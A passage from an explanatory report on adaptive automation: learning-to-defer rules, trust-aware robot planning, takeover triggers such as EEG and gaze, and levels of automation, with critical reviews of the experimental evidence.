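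The experiment used a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed and altitude, and followed a decision tree to label each object hostile or not. Following the tree correctly caught 87% of hostile objects and mislabelled 4.6% of harmless ones. The machine used a simpler tree that caught 81% of hostile objects and mislabelled 18% of harmless ones. The penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm.

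In the first part, 18 people worked through two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. A simple model roughly matched their results. It assumes that a person takes 12 seconds per object, and so finishes at most ten per round, and that the computer labels any others at random. With 15 objects, the model puts the person's rates at about 75% and 20%, both worse than the machine's. The table applies the model to three objects.

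| Machine's probability that the object is hostile | Index with up to 10 objects | Index with 15 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | −1.05 |
| 40% | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 95% | −1.10 | −2.57 |

The person helps most when the machine is unsure. When the machine is 95% sure that an object is hostile, referring the object to the person makes the expected result worse, even when the person's load is light, because the person misses 13% of hostile objects and does not see the machine's assessment.

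In the second part, 14 other people labelled objects from 12 batches of 30. The optimal policy rarely sent them more than nine objects. A "blind" policy always sent seven, chosen at random. The optimal policy had a lower average cost, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). In separate simulations, its costs were at least 15% lower.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The simulations also included a policy that sent a constant number of cases but selected them by index, and it did almost as well as the optimal one. Most of the benefit in the simulations therefore came from choosing the right cases rather than varying their number. Kaza and colleagues excluded 10 of the original 28 people in the first part because they had completed less than 55% of their tasks. These may have been the people who coped worst with a heavy load, so the estimates probably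 understate how much accuracy falls.

### Planning around hidden trust

A referral changes only the current batch in this model, but a robot's success or failure can also affect how people treat it next time. A planner can account for this with a *Markov decision process*, a model that specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. The planner chooses actions to maximize the total expected reward. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, such as a person's trust in the robot, so the planner estimates the probability of each possible value and updates these estimates after every observation.

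In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) built such a planner for a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves while a person supervises it.

| Part of the model | Values |
|---|---|
| State | Trust (high or low, hidden); last experience (reliable or faulty); task (easy or hard) |
| Robot's actions | Try alone, or ask the person to operate the arm |
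| Observation | The person lets the robot work, or interrupts |
| Reward | +3 if the robot succeeds alone; +1 if it asks for help; 0 if the person interrupts; −4 if it fails |

The robot succeeded in 97% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones. These rates are part of the model, and Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the rest from 33 people who each completed 71 trials. People nearly always let the robot do easy tasks. They let it do hard ones 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. The model also estimates how events change trust.

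| Event | High trust becomes low | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy task | 0% | 0% |
| Failure on an easy task | 71% | 0% |
| Success on a hard task | 0% | 64% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 12% |
| Asking for help on a hard task | 0% | 13% |

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that a robot can repair trust by asking for help. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimated 13% chance of repair after the robot asks has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the estimated chance is almost the same after the robot fails.

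Under the resulting policy, the system never asks for help on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it asks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. If the person does not interrupt, attempting a hard task is worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points. Allowing for interruptions reduces this to 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth 1. Based on these immediate rewards alone, the two choices break even at a probability of 0.73, so looking ahead to later trials seems to have made little difference.

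In a second experiment, 18 new people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with this robot and 69 with the other. The estimates only slightly favoured the second robot's choice not to ask, at 1.02 points for trying a hard task and 1 for asking. A robot that asked for help on every hard task would have been a useful third comparison. The same estimates imply that it would score about 76, so tracking trust probably has some benefit beyond asking more often.

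This planner gives work to people who distrust the robot, whereas the rule described at the start takes work away from them. The difference arises because the person can interrupt the robot. An interrupted attempt earns nothing, so the robot does better by asking a distrustful supervisor for help. If nobody could interrupt, every hard attempt would be worth 1.25 points, and the robot would never ask.

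In a follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave the supervisor a second job, keeping a cursor on a moving ball. The planner used the supervisor's behaviour to estimate their trust in the robot and their engagement in the second job. On hard tasks, the robot asked for help whenever engagement was low, because people who neglected the ball were probably watching the robot and ready to interrupt. When engagement was higher, it asked only if trust was low. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Only five people took part in this comparison, so it is little more than a demonstration.

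The two studies also differ on how success affects trust. In the first model, success on an easy task never repaired trust, but in the second it raised trust about as much as success on a hard task. A planner that relies on such trust estimates could allocate tasks badly with a different group of people.

Learned policies are also harder to inspect than written rules. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 review, counts nine works that learn when or how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. It finds that rules tend to fail when conditions change, but that almost none of the works on learned policies address what a policy may do, to whom, and how uncertain it may be when it acts.

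### Matching tasks to capabilities

All the methods so far need data on the kind of task they allocate. *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to allocate new kinds of task. The method describes each task by the level it requires of several capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each person or robot by its estimated level of the same capabilities. The estimates start out completely uncertain and become more precise as the system observes successes and failures. If someone has succeeded at tasks that require 0.6 for precision and failed at those that require 0.8, their precision is probably between the two, and the system can predict how they will do on an unfamiliar task that requires 0.5.

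The system converts the match into a probability of success, which Ali and colleagues call trust. It then assigns the task to whichever party has the higher expected reward:

probability of success × reward for success − cost of using that party

Suppose success is worth 10 points, and the designer chooses how many points to deduct for using a person or a robot. A person who succeeds 90% of the time, with a deduction of 3 points, has an expected reward of 6. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time, with a deduction of 0.5, has an expected reward of 6.5. The robot is more likely to fail, but it gets the task only because its deduction is smaller. Ali and colleagues suggest that the deduction might always be larger for people than for robots.

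Ali and colleagues' only numerical test simulated 800 tasks with two unnamed capabilities, and the estimates converged on the true values. The test did not cover allocation or involve people. The method also assumes that every task arrives with a correct list of requirements. For judgement-heavy work, writing that list may be as hard as deciding who should do the task. Ali and colleagues suggest negotiation when the person and the robot disagree about an assignment, but they leave the question open.

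### When the person's ability changes

A rule trained on past decisions can become outdated within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. A rule that uses their average accuracy would send them too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

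Mou and colleagues make the person's estimated accuracy depend on time. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, and also uses whether the person's last checked answer was right. They tested both on everyday photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. An ordinary deferral rule got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the photographs right, and the recurrent version got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

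Most of the improvement came from learning how performance typically changes during a session. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. This is convenient where feedback is slow, but the method mainly predicts a decline that was present in its training data. Feedback helped more when the simulated person had an unexpected lapse, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points.

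Adapting to drift has drawbacks for the people involved. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use the records to monitor individual workers. A system that classifies someone as tired also takes over more of their cases, which reduces human oversight when the system itself may be wrong.

### What nobody observes after a takeover

The system can estimate how well a person is doing only from the cases they handle. In Mou and colleagues' method, the record of a person's last checked answer doesn't change when the machine keeps a case. Suppose a rule gives a moderator cases only while their estimated accuracy is above 80%, and a bad hour lowers the estimate to 70%. The machine then takes over all the cases. The moderator recovers after lunch, but the estimate stays at 70% because no new answers arrive, so the system keeps withholding cases based on an outdated estimate.

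One remedy is to give the person some cases anyway. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a program that is told only whether the option it chose was right, while the experts' availability and accuracy change. The program usually takes the option that looks best but sometimes chooses at random. They measure its *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, and prove that it grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases, so the guaranteed limit on regret per case falls tenfold when the number of cases rises a thousandfold.

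Exploration means knowingly making some worse choices. If a system sends 2% of its cases to a moderator who is still 15 percentage points less accurate than the machine, it makes about three extra errors per thousand cases. The 20 observations it gets from those thousand cases are enough to estimate the moderator's accuracy only to within about 20 points either way. Dang and colleagues' program is more wasteful because its random choices also include every possible answer. With ten answers and two experts, only one exploratory choice in six consults a person. The rest give a random answer, which might be tolerable when sorting photographs but not when diagnosing patients.

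A machine's estimate of its own accuracy can go wrong in the same way. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model whose answers nobody checks unless the system refers them to an expert. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level of confidence, but its first five checked answers are all correct, which has about an 8% chance of happening. A system that relies on this record will accept all later answers at that level unchecked, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

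Saketos and colleagues address this problem by acting on a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises only as checked answers accumulate. This sends more cases to the expert early on, so the method also accounts for the resulting waiting time. In their tests, a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of 0.25. With no queue, the system should therefore refer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. As the queue grows, it should accept riskier answers.

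On one set of medical exam questions, the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time, even when each had given the same answer in all 20 of its attempts. A system that trusted this agreement without checking it had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. But the analysis assumes that the expert is always right, so it does not help decide whether a fallible person should keep a task.

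Neither remedy suits emergencies. After a car brakes automatically, nobody can observe whether the driver would have braked in time, so a takeover that prevented a crash can look the same as an unnecessary one. A manufacturer cannot withhold braking at random to find out. It could run the software without connecting it to the brakes, and record when the software would have intervened and what the driver did. But if drivers miss one hazard in every 100,000 episodes, as in the earlier illustration, recording 30 misses would take about three million episodes.

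## What should trigger a takeover, and what have experiments found?

Deferral rules suit work that arrives as separate cases, such as scans or posts, because the system can compare the person with the machine on each one. Flying, driving and air traffic control are continuous, so an adaptive system needs a trigger for reallocating tasks.

### From adaptive aiding to brain signals

William Rouse published his first paper on adaptive allocation between a supervisor and a computer in 1976, soon after the cockpit project in Illinois. A 1979 paper with Y.-Y. Chu extended the idea to people handling several tasks at once, and by 1988 Rouse was calling it adaptive aiding. The principle was to automate "only at those points in time when human performance needs support", as quoted in de Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*.

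This leaves open how a computer could recognise those points. In the 1980s, designers of "associate" programs, which were meant to help a pilot much as a human assistant would, tried to make the programs infer what the pilot intended. *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2007) reports that the programs inferred this mainly from the mission plan and from what the aircraft could do. For instance, a pilot who lowers the landing gear near the destination probably intends to land.

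In the 1990s Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America began to measure how people respond when the allocation of tasks changes. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1991), an early report for the US Navy, covered the effects of shifting the level of automation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether people monitor automation better after doing its job themselves for a while.

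Parasuraman and colleagues had participants work in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system ran the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. Everyone missed most of the failures during the first 40 minutes. In one group, each person then ran the engine task by hand for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did this. Control groups kept the automation on throughout. Both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed.

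The trigger in this experiment handed work back to the person, so the results do not show that takeovers help. One group got its 10 minutes of manual work on a fixed schedule, with no measurement of the individual, and its monitoring still improved. To justify measuring people, a takeover trigger should therefore beat a fixed schedule as well as a fixed allocation.

Other researchers were already trying to measure the person's state directly. In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to control an automated task. In 1996 Byrne and Parasuraman warned that using such signals effectively might take years of further work. In 1999 Frederick Freeman and colleagues used EEG to switch a tracking task between automatic and manual control.

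### Five kinds of trigger

De Greef and Arciszewski describe five kinds of trigger: critical events, the person's performance, their physiology, a model of the person, and hybrids of these.

**Critical events** are incidents, defined in advance, that threaten a mission's goals. On a warship, the computer could act when a missile comes within a certain range and the crew has not engaged it, or when an aircraft comes close before anyone has identified it. This needs no sensors on the crew, and the system can react as soon as the event occurs. But it won't react to an emergency that nobody listed, and it may take over when the crew has the situation under control. De Greef and Arciszewski note that an officer may be postponing a decision because its consequences are so serious, and the trigger cannot distinguish this officer from one who has not seen the missile. A fixed range also gives the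 crew less time to respond to faster missiles. At 15 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres per second is 50 seconds away, but one flying at 900 metres per second is less than 17 seconds away.

**Performance** triggers act when the person starts to do the job worse. They tend to act late, because people can maintain their performance for a while by trying harder. Many laboratory studies measure performance on an artificial extra task, which is impractical in real work. The real job may supply too little data. Suppose an officer normally takes 30 seconds to respond to a signal, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and only four signals arrive in ten minutes. The average of four responses has a standard error of 10 seconds, so the system could not distinguish a real slowdown of 10 seconds from ordinary variation.

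A more serious false trigger comes from how de Greef and Arciszewski measure performance. Nobody at sea knows the true identity of every ship and aircraft nearby, so their computer compares the officer's identification of each contact with its own and counts the differences. They treat a growing number of differences as a sign that the officer is falling behind, and use it together with reaction times. This is reasonable if the computer identifies contacts well. But if it starts to misclassify fishing boats as warships, an officer who identifies them correctly will differ from it more often, and the system will take contacts away from that officer. Although this system does not estimate trust, it can penalise justified disagreement in the same way as a system that does.

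**Physiological** triggers use signals such as brain activity, heart rate, skin conductance or eye movements, which the system can record continuously without giving the person extra work. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task*, Wilson and Russell (2007) report that aid triggered this way significantly improved performance in a complex aviation task. These triggers lag behind changes in workload, because the body responds only after workload has risen and most systems then average the signal over several seconds to smooth it. False triggers typically occur when a person is working hard but coping well, since their heart rate may rise because of the extra effort that keeps their performance up.

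**Models of the person** predict workload from the situation. De Greef and Arciszewski use a model by Mark Neerincx with three factors: how much of the time the person is busy, how complex the information is, and how often they must switch between tasks. As a rule of thumb, people should not be busy more than 70 to 80% of the time. In a test of the model, 18 students identified ships and aircraft around a simulated naval vessel and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The scenarios contained 9, 19 or 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 or 16, respectively, behaved in a hostile way. Rated workload rose significantly from each scenario to the next.

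A system using such a model can act before the person is overloaded, because it can count the contacts as they appear. But the model predicts the load on a typical person, so the system will take work from an experienced officer who can manage 34 contacts and may leave a tired one struggling with 19. The experiment also measured only how busy people felt, so it did not establish how many contacts it would take for them to start making mistakes.

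**Hybrid** triggers combine several measures to reduce these ambiguities. Four Dutch naval warfare officers and four assistants tried one that relied mainly on performance and partly on a model. In demanding scenarios of about 20 minutes, they performed clearly better when the system adapted than when it did not, but their ratings of workload and trust did not differ.

How a designer combines the measures affects both how many overloads the system detects and how often it gives false alarms. Suppose each of two measures detects 80% of overloads and gives a false alarm in 10% of normal periods, with independent errors. A system that requires both to agree gives false alarms in 1% of normal periods, but it detects 64% of overloads and has to wait for the second measure. A system that acts on either measure detects 96% of overloads but gives false alarms in 19% of normal periods. In practice,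 the errors may not be independent. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) warns that a single disturbance, such as a head movement, can change several signals together, and that a system may wrongly treat this as independent confirmation.

An adaptive system also needs triggers for ending an adaptation. In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) find that researchers have written more about when to start an adaptation than about how long it should last or when it should stop. They point to aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly. If the same threshold starts and ends a takeover, a person whose workload hovers around it will repeatedly gain and lose the task. Designers can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence, or evidence over a longer period, to return the task than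 to take it.

Feigh and colleagues sort triggers by whether the information comes from the operator, the system, the environment, the task, or the time and place. Their scheme includes time and place, which the five-part list leaves out. Triggering a takeover by clock avoids the risk of misjudging the operator's state but ignores changes in it, and researchers consider this method of limited use alone.

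### Brain signals in air traffic control

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a physiological trigger in a realistic simulator with 12 students nearing the end of a three-year air traffic control course in Toulouse. Each student first worked through two three-minute scenarios, one easy and one hard, while nine electrodes recorded their brain activity. A program identified the patterns that distinguished the two scenarios and set a separate threshold for each student. Its mean accuracy in distinguishing the scenarios was 75% on the calibration data.

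The students then managed traffic for two periods of 15 minutes, in random order. Each period began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. In one period, the system adapted the screen whenever the workload score, averaged over 30 seconds, rose above the student's threshold. It then:

- hid alerts that were not critical;
- highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio;
- drew a moving box around aircraft at risk of collision, in place of a change of colour;
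- removed aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.

In the other period, the screen never adapted. The system triggered more often in the hard minutes than in the easy ones (p = 0.04), and the students responded faster overall when the screen could adapt (p = 0.045). In the hard minutes, their brain-based workload score was also lower with adaptation than without (p = 0.04). The students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues describe them as confirming the result.

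This is weak evidence. Aricò and colleagues ran seven tests, and none of the results would remain significant after the standard correction for that many tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The lower brain-based score is also hard to interpret, because the same score was used both to trigger the adaptation and to measure its success. Showing fewer aircraft on the screen might change a person's brain activity without making the work easier.

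The experiment also did not include a period in which the simplified screen stayed on throughout, so the faster responses may only show that it was a better screen. Aricò and colleagues argue that constant help could leave controllers with too little to do, which is a reason to adapt the help, but they did not test this. The system was also a weak intervention because it only changed what controllers saw and never took over any of their work. A 30-second average would be too slow for many emergencies.

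### Switching control when a driver looks away

A driving experiment did reassign the task, in both directions. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) had 31 people steer a simulated car at a constant 70 kilometres per hour. Six times in each drive of about six minutes, a beep signalled them to change the CD in a player beside the steering wheel and to look at it while they did so. An eye tracker recorded whether they were looking at the screen that showed the road.

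Everyone drove under three arrangements:

- **Manual:** the driver always steered.
- **Backup:** the driver steered, but the car took over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds.
- **Forced manual:** the car steered, but it handed the steering to the driver after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds.

In both adaptive arrangements, control reverted once the driver had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds. Forced manual driving resembles a common policy in cars that steer themselves under supervision, which return control to a driver who stops paying attention. In this report's terms, it returns the task to someone who appears to over-trust the automation.

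| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the car steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| CD task score, out of 10 | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
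| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

All figures except those in the first and last rows are medians. The largest distance is a better guide to safety than the average, which favours forced manual driving because the car steered perfectly for three quarters of the time. The lane was 5 metres wide, so at 3.14 metres the centre of the car was outside it. The largest distance was significantly smaller with the backup than under either other arrangement. The difference between forced and ordinary manual driving was not significant by the strict standard Cabrall and colleagues had set (p = 0.044).

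Handing the steering to distracted drivers did not make them attentive either, and they looked away slightly more than people who had steered all along. The result supports the earlier objection to returning a task to an over-trusting person at a dangerous moment. Part of the harm came from the equipment, though, because the physical steering wheel did not turn while the car was steering. If the wheel was off centre when the driver regained control, the car swerved.

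Drivers also looked away more under the backup arrangement than in manual driving, apparently because they expected the car to take over. This did no harm in the simulator, where the automatic steering never failed and the road had no other traffic or obstacles. On a real road, having the car take over when drivers look away could encourage them to look away more.

The trigger worked fairly well, but not quickly. At 70 kilometres per hour, a car travels 29 metres in the 1.5 seconds before a switch. It took about 10 seconds after the beep, or almost 200 metres of driving, before the backup was steering for 90% of the participants. That includes the time people took to turn to the CD player, and some kept glancing back at the road. Drivers who glanced back often enough never triggered a switch, even though they were dividing their attention throughout. A few switches also happened between the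 CD tasks. Some of these were probably false triggers, because the eye tracker sometimes failed to detect a driver's eyes and the program counted this as looking away.

Cabrall and colleagues show convincingly that a perfect autopilot steers better than a person who is not looking. The same autopilot would have done better if it had never handed back the steering, so the experiment cannot show that switching beats constant automation. It also did not test a warning. An alarm after 1.5 seconds might have brought drivers' eyes back to the road and achieved much of the same benefit without a takeover.

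### Heart rate against performance

Few experiments have compared triggers. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, varied both the trigger (the person's heart rate or their performance) and the response (moving all or part of the function to the machine), and measured the number of errors. According to Vogl's summary of the published results, the benefits differed from task to task, and the heart rate trigger caused more reallocations than the performance trigger.

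More reallocations are not necessarily better. The heart-rate trigger may have detected overload that had not yet affected the work, or it may have responded to effort and excitement in people who needed no help. Counting switches cannot show which happened. If every switch takes some of the person's attention, as in the switching model of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, a sensitive trigger has to prevent more errors to make up for the attention lost.

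Performance triggers can add to people's strain, because people may experience a takeover as a reprimand. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) summarises experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people sometimes reported higher workload, tiredness and anxiety when automation responded to poor performance than when it responded to events or they controlled it themselves. If a system also uses such ratings or bodily signs of strain as triggers, the strain caused by its takeovers could trigger more of them.

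### What the reviews found

In *Adapting to the human*, Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese (2024) searched a decade of research on autonomy that adapts to people and narrowed 245 articles to 60. They catalogued the triggers, kinds of adaptation and effects on people that the articles studied. Vogl cites the review as evidence that the field now considers trust and coordination between people and machines as well as workload.

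A larger review, *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), examined 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate mental workload. Only 11 estimated it in real time, and only seven tested a system that responded to the estimate while people worked. Another 64 proposed such a system without testing it.

The reviewed studies also differ in what their classifiers are trained to detect. To train a classifier, researchers have to label each piece of data as high or low workload. Das and colleagues found that 41 studies used objective labels, such as the difficulty of the task, and 21 used people's own ratings. A classifier trained on task difficulty learns to recognise hard tasks, even though some people find those tasks easy. Ratings reflect the individual, but people usually give them after the task. If someone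 rates a 15-minute task once, all 450 of its two-second segments get the same label, including any quiet ones.

Classifiers were less accurate on people they had not trained on. Accuracy averaged 85.6% in 44 studies that tested classifiers on the same people and 80.3% in 13 that tested them on new ones. This comparison probably understates the problem, because it compares different studies with different tasks. In one study, a classifier was right 95% of the time within a level of difficulty, 72% across levels and 54% on a different task.

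Even 80% accuracy may be too low for a trigger, because when overload is rare, most triggers will be false. If a controller is overloaded 5% of the time and the classifier is right 80% of the time in both overloaded and normal periods, only about one trigger in six will be justified. That may be acceptable if the automation only tidies the controller's screen, but it would be intolerable if the automation takes over the aircraft.

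The seven systems that researchers tested give some grounds for optimism. In one, eight licensed pilots in a virtual cockpit received cues that depended on their brain activity. They spent more time at a suitable level of workload and completed more of the task. In another, 24 people drove a simulated car that adjusted how strongly it guided the steering wheel based on their gaze and steering. They kept to their lane better than with fixed guidance and reported less workload and more trust. A third system allocated tasks to drivers based on their EEG and produced only modest gains. The first two systems left at least part of the task with the person, so their results are weak evidence about full takeovers.

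Unlike these small studies, Johnson's paper appears to offer a combined estimate from 35 experiments. It reports effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35, safety by 0.30, workload by 0.50 and trust by 0.40.

These figures are not safe to use. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, and the paper has only 22 references, several of them books, reviews or theory. At least two studies cited for specific results are missing from the references. The statistics promised in the methods section on how much results varied between studies are also missing. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which would be a strange coincidence because an interval's width depends on how many studies measured the outcome and how much they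 disagreed.

Johnson also concludes that triggers based on the person's state work best, followed by those based on events and then performance. Johnson gives no numbers for this ranking, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Testing it would be useful because, if it holds, a heart-rate trigger should generally beat a performance trigger, whereas Lagu's results depended on the task.

### Detecting a state, forecasting harm and helping

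Vogl, a researcher at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, argues that the field has often conflated three claims: that a system can detect a change in a person's state, that it can forecast whether the change will lead to harm, and that a particular intervention would help. Each claim needs its own evidence. A pilot's heart rate may rise without any danger, and when there is danger, a takeover may make it worse.

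Vogl proposes six layers, each of which limits what the next may conclude:

1. **Sensing** collects data on the person, the task and the surroundings.
2. **Signal quality** removes or marks data that are unreliable.
3. **Baseline and context** compares the data with what is normal for this person in this situation.
4. **State inference** considers which mental states could explain the data, and may leave the question open.
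5. **Forecasting** estimates the chance of a defined event within a defined time.
6. **Policy** decides whether any permitted action is better than doing nothing.

The fourth layer is optional. A system that cannot distinguish fatigue from effort may still be able to predict from behaviour that an aircraft will drift off course. Vogl allows the system to make this prediction without the fourth layer, provided that researchers have validated that method separately.

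An invented example shows how the layers work. A pilot is flying an approach by hand, and head movements spoil the EEG, so the system discards it. The other signals are raised, but no more than usual at this stage, so the system does nothing. Then the pilot's gaze narrows, radio replies slow down and the aircraft begins to wander. The system still cannot identify the cause, but it forecasts that the aircraft will stray too far from its path within 30 seconds, so it postpones a minor reminder that was about to appear. It does not take the controls, because a forecast of trouble is not evidence that a takeover would help, and its designers have not authorised one.

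The framework can delay a system or stop it from acting when it should, a drawback Vogl partly acknowledges by listing delay and unnecessary abstention among the things to measure. If each of six layers passes good evidence 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the system will act in only 53% of the cases where it should. Vogl has not tested whether the extra checks improve decisions, and says they are not worth their complexity if they don't. The distinction between the three claims is useful even if the architecture fails.

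Most of the research supports only the first claim, that a system can detect a person's workload. Of the 75 studies that Das and colleagues reviewed, 68 detected workload but did not test a response to it. Aricò and colleagues also found some evidence for detection, as their system triggered more often when traffic was heavy.

The second claim has the least support. Neither Aricò and colleagues nor Cabrall and colleagues predicted which person was about to make a mistake and then checked whether it happened. In Cabrall's manual drives, steering got worse on average while people changed the CD. That justifies concern about distracted drivers as a group, but it doesn't show that a 1.5-second glance predicts a dangerous drift by a particular driver. Such predictions are also hard to test once the system intervenes, as with automatic braking.

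The evidence for the third claim is favourable but narrow. The 1996 monitoring experiment, the naval trial and the driving study all found benefits from changing the allocation, but they mostly compared adaptation with no adaptation, rather than with a warning or permanent help. The driving study gives the clearest support for a takeover, but it used automation that could not fail.

These experiments rarely used trust to trigger a takeover. The naval and steering-guidance experiments measured trust as an outcome, but their triggers were performance, workload, brain activity, heart rate or gaze. Other experiments did act on trust, but Okamura and Yamada's cue and Srinivasan and Thomason's explanations did not change who did the task. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot comes closest to reallocating work based on trust, but it gave work to the person when trust was low. Vogl cites a 2025 study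 by Rindfuss and colleagues that modelled changes in trust from physiology and behaviour, and notes that the study's results may not apply to new people.

Studies therefore show that under-trust in a machine can be detected and, to some extent, forecast, but they offer almost no evidence about the effects of taking the task from the person. Srinivasan and Thomason's ratings predict when people will reject good advice, which is a forecast of a kind. To test takeovers, an experiment would have to use the same estimate of trust to trigger a takeover for some people and a warning for others. The automation would also have to be wrong sometimes, so that some distrust is justified and some takeovers do harm.

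## How much of the task should the machine take, and what does it cost the person?

Any such experiment would also have to fix how much of the task changes hands, because a machine can take over one part and leave the rest. The usual yardstick is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Inagaki gives a simplified version:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does all the work |
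| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

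From level 6 upwards, a takeover can happen without the person doing anything. (Consent and veto are matters of authority, which come later.)

A single level rarely describes a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For example, the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision tracks nearby aircraft and predicts conflicts without help from the crew. Inagaki puts it only at level 4 for deciding, because it recommends one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The system cannot fly the manoeuvre, so the pilots do.

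A takeover can be confined to a single stage in the same way. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the aircraft's computer may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet. The computer then chooses what the crew hears, while the crew continues to fly. A takeover of the last stage can be just as narrow. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded at once to a ground warning but left the speed brakes extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction would have prevented the crash. Hardly any pilot would want maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so the computer could have corrected that setting and left the escape manoeuvre to the crew.

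*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives some evidence that leaving the person part of the job keeps them alert. The study compared manual control of a simulated aircraft with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Tracking was worst under manual control, but pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation.

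### What more automation costs

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage or also takes on later stages. They looked at four main outcomes: performance while the automation works, workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), and return-to-manual performance (how well people do the task when the automation fails).

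The experiments measured outcomes in very different units, so Onnasch and colleagues used rank correlations. A value of +1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
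| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked but harm their performance when it failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without doing worse after a failure, although some had hoped that a medium degree would avoid this trade-off.

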